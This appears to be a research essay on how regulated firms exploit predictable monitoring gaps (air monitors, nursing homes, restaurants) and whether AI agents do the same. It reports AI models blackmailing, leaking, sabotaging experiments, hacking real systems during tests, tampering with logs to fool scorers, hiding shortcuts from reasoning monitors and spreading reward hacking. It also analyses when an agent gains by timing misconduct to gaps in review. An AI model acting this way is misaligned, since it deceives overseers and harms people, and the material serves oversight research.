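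The loss of staff probably reduced the chance that someone would follow up a suspicious trade, but the effect on detection is uncertain. WilmerHale expects a new SEC office for AI and analytics to find anomalies sooner, which could make up for some of the lost investigators. If the usual delay holds, most prosecutions over trades made in fiscal 2026 will come around 2028. Executives' reported trades are already public, so researchers could compare the profits on those trades before and after the cuts without waiting for enforcement cases.

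## How firms behave around predictable gaps in monitoring

The SEC's month-long closure in 2018–19 came with little warning, but other gaps in oversight recur on a predictable schedule. One used to occur every weeknight, when US shares traded overnight.

### Overnight share trading

Blue Ocean, a private trading venue, runs a session from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern Time. According to FINRA, it has handled 95% of overnight trading since it opened. FINRA fined it $550,000 for inadequate checks, particularly on thinly traded, low-priced shares. The venue relied mainly on one employee, who manually reviewed one report on low-priced shares and another on possible wash sales, in which the same person is behind both sides of a trade.

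FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Alternative Trading System for AML and Supervision Failures* adds that the employee did this once a week and lacked meaningful training or experience. The reports flagged about 3,500 transactions a week in total, so even a full 40-hour week of review would have allowed only about 41 seconds for each. Nobody at the venue looked for layering or similar schemes.

These facts establish a gap in surveillance, but they do not show that manipulators used it. The Trade's *Blue Ocean faces half a million dollar fine* reports that at least 270,000 times between November 2023 and December 2024, a subscriber placed an order within half a second of its previous order in the same share, and the venue did not detect this. That is the most suggestive detail, but ordinary automated trading also produces rapid orders. Many subscribers are brokers passing on their customers' orders,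 so consecutive orders may come from unrelated people. Blue Ocean settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Liquidity is also low overnight. Overnight trading made up only 0.8% of US share trading between April and June 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The article quotes a J.P. Morgan analyst's warning of wider spreads and larger short-term price moves. Low liquidity alone could therefore attract manipulators to overnight trading, although most of the contracts that make manipulation profitable depend on daytime prices.

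Blue Ocean began introducing automated monitoring in November 2025, which offers a way to separate the two explanations. The venue could also run the new software on its older order records and compare the results. If suspicious orders fell after that date while liquidity stayed the same, that would suggest traders had been taking advantage of weak surveillance.

That comparison may soon become harder. Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange's Arca platform and others were due to start their own overnight sessions on 6 December 2026 and stay open 23 hours a day on weekdays. The exchanges, which earn money from trading, say they will offer deeper and more transparent markets. The overnight session had no official combined price feed as of July, according to InvestmentNews' *Round-the-clock trading is coming, but retail investors are already there* (2026). If the exchanges deliver what they promise,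 liquidity and surveillance will improve together, and a fall in manipulation could be due to either.

### Air monitors that run one day in six

Satellites provide an independent record of air pollution, whereas nobody has one of overnight manipulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the amount of fine particles in the air, and state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether each county complies. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run daily and $21,000 to run every sixth day. It therefore let many sites run one day in six and published the calendar in advance.

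Counties have good reason to care about the readings, because if a county exceeds the limit, its factories face stricter rules and its local government can lose federal highway money.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compares air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites where monitoring took place every sixth day. It uses satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013, taken at about 10:30 each morning, of how much sunlight the particles in the air block. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. It stayed level over the five unmonitored days and dipped sharply on the sixth, when monitoring took place. An opportunity effect is very unlikely because monitored days fall equally often on every day of the week, and neither the weather nor demand for a factory's products follows a six-day cycle.

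Zou also looked at places where nobody had a reason to time pollution around the monitoring calendar. There was no dip at sites with daily monitoring, or at more than 800 sites that measure hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day calendar, but have no legal limit to meet. The most convincing test uses 490 sites where agencies retired a monitor that ran every sixth day. The calendar applies nationwide, so Zou could tell which days the monitor would have run. The dip was 2.1% while the monitors were in place and disappeared after they were retired.

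Zou found that after monitors were retired, pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and changed little on the other five, compared with sites in the same state that kept their monitors. If polluters had been moving their dirtiest work away from monitored days, pollution on the other five days should have fallen once the monitor was gone. The lack of a fall suggests that someone had been suppressing pollution on monitored days rather than postponing it.

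However, the evidence against postponement is weaker than it looks. If firms move work out of a monitored day and spread it over five unmonitored ones, pollution on each of the five rises by only a fifth as much as it falls on the monitored day. A 1.6% gap would therefore require unmonitored days to be only about 0.3% dirtier than they would otherwise have been. Zou estimated a rise of 0.87% across all days after retirement, and even that was not statistically significant, so a change of 0.3% would have been very hard to detect.

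### How much a 1.6% gap could hide

The gap is a percentage of all particles in the air, including dust and exhaust from people who don't know the monitoring schedule. If the sources that responded to the schedule produced 5% of local particles, they must have cut their emissions by nearly a third on monitored days.

The gap varied widely with recent pollution. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's reading had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, but there was almost no gap when the air had recently been clean. If a 7% gap persisted and ground-level particles followed the satellite pattern, a county with a true average of 15.8 would have recorded about 14.9 and passed.

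Zou suspects that local governments coordinated some of the reductions, because the agencies that run the monitors see last month's readings and factories usually don't. Local agencies can also issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. In records from 346 areas, they were about 10% more likely to start a warning on a monitored day. The difference accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, and issuing a warning is legal. Much of the behaviour Zou found may therefore have gamed the measurement without breaking any rule.

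The ability to adjust production also mattered. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers. These manufacturers run at about 60% of capacity, so they can presumably move production between days more easily than a coal plant that runs around the clock.

### The Inspector General's analysis

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) examined the same problem with newer data, covering 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. Fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher when monitors scheduled to run every third day were off, and about 4% higher when daily monitors were off. The result for monitors scheduled to run every sixth day was inconclusive.

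Zou had found almost the opposite, with a clear gap at sites monitored one day in six and a gap of less than 0.3% at sites monitored one day in three. The two studies cover different periods and measure pollution differently. The Inspector General used modelled estimates that combine satellite and weather data with monitor readings, and those readings are missing on the days in question. A daily monitor is off only when something interrupts it, and the cause could also raise pollution, as when a wildfire cuts the power. Both studies found a gap in some places, but attributing the 9% figure to gaming would require a test like the one with retired monitors.

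Air quality was significantly worse on average when the monitor was off at 36% of sites with intermittent monitors, compared with 4% of sites with daily ones. Some sites had cleaner air when the monitor was off. The Inspector General found no sign of malicious behaviour at any site, but described a company in Texas that received readings from a nearby state monitor every five minutes. A news organisation alleged that the company used the readings to adjust its emissions. Oklahoma gave one of the company's other plants the same kind of access, then withdrew it after an allegation that a company was changing its operations to stay under the limit.

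The EPA has since stopped publishing the calendar, starting with the one for 2025, according to Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026). This may not achieve much by itself, because state and local agencies, which Zou suspects of coordinating reductions, still receive the calendar. A company that learns one sampling date can also work out the rest as long as the cycle stays regular. Daily monitoring removes the scheduled gap, and the share of fine-particle sites on intermittent schedules fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

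### Monitors that stop on bad days

Even daily monitoring leaves gaps if the people being monitored control the equipment. The EPA typically allows a monitor to miss up to 25% of its required readings each quarter and ignores the missing days when it calculates averages.

*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) began with a monitor on the roof of a fire station in Jersey City that recorded nothing for 13 days in September 2013, including during a notorious traffic jam at a nearby bridge. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The researchers then looked at 21 pollution warnings that the city issued between 2007 and 2014. The monitor normally captured 88% of its data, but on warning days the rate was 28 percentage points lower, equivalent to about six extra days of missing data.

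Those six days could be bad luck, particularly at a monitor that had already attracted suspicion. Mu and colleagues therefore tested 1,359 monitors, comparing each one's record with what it would have looked like if the warnings had come on random dates. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in at least 14 metropolitan areas. Within a state, a monitor was 64% more likely to look suspicious if its county was already breaching the limits.

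EPA officials told Mu and colleagues that the shutdowns could be innocent, because agencies take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. The researchers reply that the monitors then missed the peaks they were supposedly being prepared to measure. Still, strategic shutdowns do not seem to be widespread. An internal EPA analysis from 2022, described by the EPA Office of Inspector General, found no general tendency for data to go missing on polluted days. Although 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitors (6%) had that pattern, chance could account for many of them.

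An audit would have been unlikely to catch an agency that switched off a monitor. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, the EPA discussed about 20 data points in detail. The Inspector General estimates that the agency's fine-particle records alone contained about 446,000 data points over the three years the audit covered.

### Nursing homes between inspections

Inspectors visit US nursing homes without announcing the date, but managers can roughly predict it. Each home must be inspected at least every 15 months, and 74% of inspections take place 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that the weekly chance of an inspection is close to zero for about 35 weeks after an inspection and then climbs steeply.

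The index of effort combines several measures, most of them from daily payroll records, such as total staff hours per resident, registered nurses' hours and weekend hours. A nursing home also scores higher if it rarely restrains its residents or gives them antipsychotic drugs. Effort jumps in the week of an inspection, when homes appear to call in extra staff. It stays somewhat elevated for about 20 weeks, while inspectors may return to check that the home has corrected its faults. It then settles at a low level and rises again as the next inspection approaches. Effort rises sooner in states with shorter inspection cycles, which is strong evidence that homes respond to the risk of inspection.

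Patient survival follows the same pattern as effort. A one-standard-deviation increase in effort within a home is associated with 5.4% fewer deaths over the following four weeks. Outside inspection week, effort varies over the cycle by only about 0.15 of a standard deviation, so deaths differ by less than 1% between the best and worst weeks. Homes do not appear to admit healthier patients before an inspection, as there was no detectable change in patients' predicted survival.

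A difference of under 1% still matters in an industry this large. Gandhi and colleagues model how homes weigh the cost of effort against the risk of inspection, and estimate that the threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year. That figure is uncertain because it compares the current system with one without inspections, which no home in the data experienced. They also estimate that making the same number of inspections unpredictable would save about 89 more lives a year (10%), and that a perfectly regular schedule would save 12.9% fewer. An earlier version of the paper, from November 2025, equated unpredictability with 12% more inspections instead of 10%.

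The estimate for unpredictable inspections requires less guesswork. If one inspection a year were equally likely to fall in any week, the weekly risk would be about 2%, which homes already face at some point in each cycle. Effort rises quickly as the risk grows from zero and more slowly after that, so a small constant risk produces more effort on average than a large risk confined to a few months. But the homes in the data were used to a predictable cycle, and managers might respond differently if an inspection could come at any time.

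Preparation also affects what inspectors learn. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, conclude that inspection ratings are unlikely to reflect a nursing home's absolute quality, although they do predict which homes are better.

### Restaurants that know the inspector is in the building

Restaurants can respond to much shorter notice. In Las Vegas, health inspectors often check several restaurants in the same casino or shopping mall on one visit. The first restaurant gets no warning, but the others may have time to clean up. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) used 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants to compare each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later.

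Restaurants inspected first received 21% more demerits (penalty points) and 31% more citations for critical violations, the type most directly related to food poisoning, than those inspected later. A series of tests gave little support to the alternative explanations that inspectors started with the restaurants they suspected most or grew tired during the visit. The difference was also concentrated in violations that staff can fix quickly, as we would expect if staff at the later restaurants were using the warning.

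*Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018), an earlier study of Los Angeles, found smaller effects. It compared days when a restaurant or food shop had the only inspection at its site with days when inspectors checked several businesses there. Inspectors found 7.75% more violations on single-inspection days, and 16% more of the most serious kind. The data did not record the order of inspections, so the multiple-inspection days included businesses that were inspected first and had no warning, which probably made the effect look smaller.

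Both studies measure concealment during a visit, not how restaurants behave for the rest of the year. If the surprise inspections in Las Vegas revealed the normal state of the kitchens, inspectors who came later missed about 17% of the demerits and 24% of the critical violations. Monitoring density was the same, since they examined just as many restaurants, but the detection probability fell because the evidence was gone by the time they looked.

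### Comparing the sizes of the effects

| Study | Comparison | Average difference | Where more was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou | Unmonitored days against monitored days | 1.6% more particles | Over 7% after a month above the limit |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Middle of the cycle against its best weeks | Under 1% more deaths | Larger for patients already at high risk |
| Makofske (Las Vegas) | First inspection of a visit against later ones | 21% more demerits | 31% more critical violations |
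| Makofske (Los Angeles) | Only inspection that day against one of several | 7.75% more violations | 16% more of the most serious violations |

The restaurant effects are probably larger partly because those studies count only violations. Most particles in the air and most deaths in nursing homes would occur regardless of how the firms behaved, so even a large response by some firms changes the totals very little. The stakes explain some of the variation within each study, most clearly for air pollution. Restaurants lose more points for serious violations, but some may also be easier to fix quickly.

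None of the averages is close to the concentration ratio of 10 in the opening illustration. At a ratio of 1.3, thin windows that contain a tenth of all actions would contain about 13% of the bad ones, compared with 53% at a ratio of 10. A reviewer who ignored the timing of misconduct would make only a small error at the lower ratio.

### Inspection calendars and reviews of AI agents

Scheduled reviews of AI agents resemble these cases in that the gaps recur and most of what happens in them is harmless. Reviewed periods may also look better than unreviewed ones, so an estimate of misconduct based only on reviewed work could be too low.

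Firms can learn a monitoring schedule more easily than AI agents can. The EPA published its calendar, and a nursing home's managers remember when the last inspector came. An agent often starts a task with no memory of earlier ones, so it would have to work out the schedule from documents it can read or notes other agents have left. Random sampling of the kind Anthropic uses follows no calendar, although an agent might recognise that its type of traffic is thinly sampled. Human review that happens only on weekdays is much more like the EPA's schedule.

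An AI agent's actions are also easier to review later if a complete log survives, whereas nobody can go back to collect a filter sample of the air from an earlier day or inspect a kitchen as it was before the staff cleaned it. This advantage depends on who controls the log, because an agent with permission to change its own logging would be in the same position as the local agencies that can switch off their own monitors.

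The modest averages may be the finding that applies least to AI agents. They combine many firms with different managers, costs and incentives, and the Inspector General found worse air during the gaps at only about a third of intermittent sites. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so they are likely to behave alike in similar circumstances. If one copy exploits a gap, thousands of others may too, and that model's concentration ratio could be far higher than any average across firms.

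## Whether AI agents act differently when they are not watched

Copies of one AI model could exploit a gap in oversight together only if the model responds to oversight. Three claims about how models respond are easily confused. One is that a model changes its behaviour when it is told about monitoring. Another is that it changes its behaviour when it infers that it is probably being tested; the ability to recognise tests is called evaluation awareness. The most serious is that an agent saves harmful actions for moments when reviewers are unlikely to look. Only this last claim implies that harmful actions would cluster in time, since a model could react strongly to monitoring notices and tests without postponing any harmful action.

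No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether AI agents postpone misconduct until review is less likely. Such a test would leave an opportunity to cause harm open for many steps, vary the chance of review over those steps, and record whether and when the agent acted. Most existing experiments describe the oversight once and then count the runs in which the model misbehaves. They can show whether a model takes oversight into account at all, which it would have to do to time its misconduct.

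### Telling a model that someone is watching

The simplest experiments add a sentence about monitoring to a model's instructions. One tested 22 models from nine developers in simulated workplaces where a model could blackmail an executive, leak confidential documents, or cancel an emergency call and let someone die. Some instructions said that a compliance team would review the model's actions, some said that no human would see them, and others did not mention review. Each figure below is the share of 100 runs in which the model took the harmful action.

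| Model and action | Told of review | Review not mentioned | Told nobody will look |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, blackmail | 71% | 91% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, blackmail | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, leaking | 65% | 54% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, blackmail | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 behaved roughly as the claim predicts, though most of the difference came from the promise of review. Telling it that nobody would look raised its leak rate by only four points, which could be chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro is harder to explain, because it leaked more often when told about the compliance team than when the instructions didn't mention review. That 11-point rise may also be chance, but it gives no sign that the prospect of review made the model leak less. Perhaps the model treated the promise that nobody would look as permission.

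A notice about review can also hint at what the developer wants. An explicit instruction not to endanger people cut GPT-4.1's blackmail rate to 9%, compared with 71% after the mention of a compliance team. Some of the drop to 71% may therefore have come from the model treating "compliance" as an instruction rather than responding to the chance of being caught. The same ambiguity applies to Ozer and Nti's note promising human review, which clearly reduced cheating in only two of five models.

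*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that telling a model it is unobserved is itself information, and that a human subject told the same thing could reasonably suspect a trick. The paper's experiment therefore leaves observation out, which avoids arousing suspicion but means the experiment cannot show how a model would respond to a change in oversight.

The zeros in the table may reflect this kind of suspicion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also never blackmailed anyone, identified the scenario as a test and refused. A model that recognizes the test has no reason to believe the claim that nobody is watching, so its refusals are weak evidence of what it would do in a real office when nobody is.

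Some experiments measure reactions unrelated to harm. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates about machine consciousness, each among four copies of GPT-5.2. They told the copies that researchers were evaluating them, that an automated system was, or that nobody was. Their main measure was vocabulary variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Over ten rounds, this ratio rose by 24.9% when the copies were told that university researchers were evaluating the debate, and by 20.6% when they were told that it was isolated and unmonitored.

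That difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Vocabulary differed significantly only between the debates under evaluation and those with an audience of researchers who were not evaluating anyone. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also report a replication in which three of four group averages matched to the first decimal place. With 20 debates in each group and this much variation between debates, two independent runs should typically differ by a couple of percentage points, so such a close match makes the replication less reassuring than it seems. Even a reliable result would show only that a model's style depends on the audience described to it.

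### Recognising a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

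A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. To check for this, Anthropic examines a model's internal activity during audits and judges whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic judged that it had in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about the direction or size of the change. A model that becomes more careful in a test would receive the same score as one that becomes more reckless.

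*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), gives the clearest case of a model behaving better when told it is being tested. The experimenter took a task built to tempt models into cheating and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results come from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

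In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved performance in opposite directions.

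The two results are compatible because the line added to Fable 5.2's task revealed both that the task was a benchmark and what it measured. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill may bypass a restriction it would otherwise respect. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

An AI agent can also use the belief that its surroundings are artificial as an excuse. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs when AISI tested it on a cybersecurity exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, on grounds that did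 not support the conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model's stated belief that it is in a simulation is therefore poor evidence that it would have behaved well if it had thought the situation was real.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested sometimes seems to make little difference to its behaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in an invented AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the models had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in seven of the 12 runs in which it said it suspected a test and four of the eight in which it did not. These numbers are too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

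These results do not give reviewers a correction to apply to test scores. Reviewers could treat a test result as a lower limit on misconduct in real use if models always behaved better in tests, but that assumption would have been wrong for the six OpenAI models.

### Tests that nobody was monitoring

A model may not be monitored while it is being tested. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), monitors that read models' reasoning already covered many of the company's training runs and a significant majority of its internal coding agents' work, but not these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

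More monitoring would not have been enough by itself. An OpenAI team noticed and examined unauthorised communication between agents in late May, but nobody recognised what it meant, and the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not learn of its significance.

Comparing these tests with OpenAI's monitored products would show misconduct heavily concentrated where monitoring was absent. But the agents did not choose to be unmonitored, and the tests differed from the products in other ways. When OpenAI later reran this kind of test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. The lack of monitoring may explain none of that difference.

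The tests also gave agents an unusual incentive to cheat. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 problems, yet these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. An unsolved problem was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one. This is a large opportunity effect, since an agent has the most to gain from cheating when it cannot solve a problem honestly.

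The independent evaluator METR examined the agents' reasoning in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many agents expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject dishonest answers, although OpenAI had not included such a check. Some tried to tamper with the record. In every case METR saw, the stated aim of the tampering was to deceive the scorer, not a person. The agents showed little interest in hiding their written reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train on it. They apparently cared about what might lower their score, rather than about being watched in general.

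*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during tests that their instructions had called a simulation. Anthropic found these cases only by going back through its records. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and Anthropic did not find the fourth case, from January, until August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no further cases of similar severity.

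That search is the closest equivalent here to the re-examination of Arthur Andersen's clients, because it did not depend on anyone first suspecting a particular run. But it covered only one kind of misconduct, and the seven-month delay shows that a complete log is useful only if people know which parts of it to search.

Developers and testers have since started to close this gap. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has introduced real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Both also tightened their controls on internet access, so a fall in incidents will not show how much the monitoring contributed.

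### How training could produce concentration without planning

AI agents could misbehave more where their work isn't reviewed, even if they never think about being caught. Developers train models partly by penalising bad conduct that reviewers find. If reviewed situations look different from unreviewed ones, a model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the reviewed ones.

Suppose that each round of training cuts misconduct in reviewed situations by a fraction c, and that a share g of this improvement carries over to unreviewed situations. If misconduct was equally common in both at the start, then after n rounds

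concentration ratio = [(1 − gc) / (1 − c)]ⁿ

The figures below assume that 5% of actions are bad at first and that each of ten rounds cuts misconduct in reviewed situations by 20%.

| Improvement that carries over | Bad actions, reviewed situations | Bad actions, unreviewed situations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.54% | 0.54% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.54% | 0.69% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0.54% | 1.74% | 3.2 |
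| None | 0.54% | 5.00% | 9.3 |

If half of each improvement carries over to unreviewed situations, another ten rounds of training would raise the concentration ratio from 3.2 to 10.5, even though misconduct in unreviewed situations would fall to 0.61%. The ratio can therefore rise while conduct improves everywhere.

The pattern would appear in time only if something the agent could recognise varied with the time of day or week. Suppose that people work alongside agents on weekdays and leave them to run alone at weekends, and that reviewers look mostly at weekday sessions. Training would then improve conduct in sessions with human replies, and misconduct would seem to cluster at weekends, even if the agent did not know what day it was. A credible announcement that weekend work was now under review should immediately change the behaviour of an agent that weighs its chance of being caught, but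 a trained habit would persist until developers trained on weekend examples too.

Fable 5.2 may be an example of improvement that carried over only in part. On a benchmark of tasks designed to tempt models, it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Opus 5.5, and it hardly cheated on most tasks. But it did cheat when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. This could be because training mainly removed cheating from recognisable traps, or because the model spots traps and behaves well only in them.

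Unreviewed conduct can also get worse. When OpenAI looked back at a training run behind the July incident, it found that training had reinforced complex forms of cheating, which became more common as the run went on. If undetected cheating earns a reward, misconduct in unreviewed situations can rise above its starting level of 5%, which is the maximum possible in the calculation above.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

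If that share is out of all shortcuts, 100 shortcuts before the mistake would include 89 open ones and 11 that a reader of the reasoning would miss. Afterwards there would be about 35 open and 20 hidden, so the total would have fallen by nearly half while the hidden ones almost doubled. If the percentages are instead shares of all tasks, hidden shortcuts more than tripled. Misconduct became more concentrated in what the model leaves unsaid, rather than in particular periods. The case shows how penalising visible misconduct can make the rest harder to find, and Google gives it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

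### Cheating that spreads between agents

Misconduct can also cluster because agents influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming tasks where one of the automatic tests was faulty. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed this test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

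Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of each member's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and there were no examples to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a statement, included only in the teams' instructions, that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. When lone agents received the same statement, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. The statement had a larger effect than many of the monitoring notices described earlier.

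Once cheating started, it spread among agents. Of the agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and seeing the cheat rejected did little to deter them. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Spread of this kind produces bursts that follow no oversight schedule. In the July incident, activity on the agents' message board peaked on Saturday 11 July. METR's timeline suggests that the peak came about because OpenAI had launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and hundreds switched to the attack after one agent shared a discovery early on the Saturday. Activity fell the next day, when many of the runs ended. A count of bad actions by day of the week would show a striking concentration at the weekend, but for the question of timing those actions amount to roughly one event, which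 could as easily have happened on a weekday.

### Whether an agent could time its actions

The conditions set out earlier for timing misconduct were that oversight varies, the offender can learn how it varies, the act can wait, and later review is unlikely to catch it. Oversight of AI agents clearly varies, as the unmonitored tests show, but it is much less certain what agents know about it. The agents in the July incident had read a public paper on their benchmark and wrongly inferred that a check existed. An agent with such a mistaken belief might wait for a gap in oversight that isn't there, or act when reviewers are most likely to look.

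Most agents also have little time to wait. An hour-long session can include better and worse moments to act, but the agent can't wait for a weekend or staff holiday. The July agents ran for much longer, and their message board outlasted individual runs, so agents could leave information for each other. Long-running agents with shared notes are most like the nursing-home manager who remembers the last inspection.

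Reviewers can check an agent's actions later if the logs survive, but they may not recognise everything in them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they expected. In one simulation, AISI had models try to get out of a restricted environment while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. With the weakest protection, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. The model refused in 64% of runs, so these successes made up about 16% of all runs. The test measured what a model can do with its safeguards off, not what it tends to do, but it suggests that detection probability can fall while monitoring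 density stays the same.

### What an AI model has to lose

A penalty deters only if it matters to the offender at the time of the act, as the threat of prison does to a trader. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves, but usually only after the session has ended. Retraining changes later versions, and it is unclear whether that prospect affects how a model behaves while it works.

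Some models do take account of detection. In one run by Lynch et al., Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it openly cancelled the experiment, its colleagues would notice and probably restart it, so it secretly sabotaged the work. It was trying to protect the result, and its reasoning at that point did not mention punishment. In the earlier formula, (1 − p)G − pF, this corresponds to a penalty F of zero, because the agent would lose only its gain if detected.

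An agent like this has little reason to wait for a gap in monitoring if detection is always unlikely. If the chance of detection is 5% now and 1% later, it expects to keep 95% of the gain by acting now and 99% by waiting, so a 5% chance of losing the opportunity makes waiting the worse choice. Waiting becomes far more attractive if monitors would stop the act 90% of the time now and 1% of the time later. Strong live monitoring with gaps therefore gives such an agent more reason to time its actions than weak monitoring does.

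An audit months later would not deter this agent if its gain was already secure. The later audit in the trader example deterred misconduct only because the trader faced a heavy penalty. For an AI agent, a late audit is useful mainly because it lets developers correct the next version and repair the damage.

Where agents do respond to penalties, imposing the maximum penalty for a first offence leaves no further penalty to deter a second. In the July incident, some agents believed they had already spoiled their own score by seeing an answer they should not have seen. METR found that other agents recruited them for risky experiments that might help the group, arguing that the recruits had nothing left to lose.

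Developers can also reward honesty more. After the incident, OpenAI expanded training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Honest work on the 198 unsolved problems had gained an agent almost nothing. If stopping earns a reward, an agent has less to gain by cheating instead, even when nobody is checking.

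## When reviews should be random and when they should be scheduled

Reviewers who cannot check everything must decide which moments to check and whether to announce the checks in advance. Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines this as a mathematical model in which an inspector verifies that another party follows legal rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability.

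### One inspection in two days

Suppose an inspector can make only one visit in two days. The inspectee can break the rules on one of those days, gaining G if the inspector is absent and losing F if the inspector is there. If the inspector always comes on the same day, the inspectee will break the rules on the other. Any other pattern that the inspectee can work out has the same flaw, because it reveals which day will have no visit.

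Tossing a coin to choose the day of the visit helps less if the inspectee can see when the inspector comes. Let G be 100 and F be 2,000, and suppose the inspectee behaves on the first day and watches. Half the time, the inspector comes that day, and the inspectee can misbehave on the second day without being caught and gain 100. Otherwise, the inspectee knows the visit will come on the second day and behaves again. Waiting therefore yields an average gain of 50.

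The inspector can do much better by changing the odds. If q is the chance of a visit on the first day, violating on that day is worth (1 − q)G − qF, while waiting is worth qG. Raising q makes waiting more attractive and violating at once less so, which means that the inspectee's best option is worth least when the two are equal:

q = G / (2G + F)

With these numbers q is about 4.5%, so the inspector should hold the visit back on the first day more than 95% of the time. A small risk of a visit is enough to deter a violation on the first day, and an unused visit deters one on the second. The inspectee can then expect to gain only 4.5 instead of 50.

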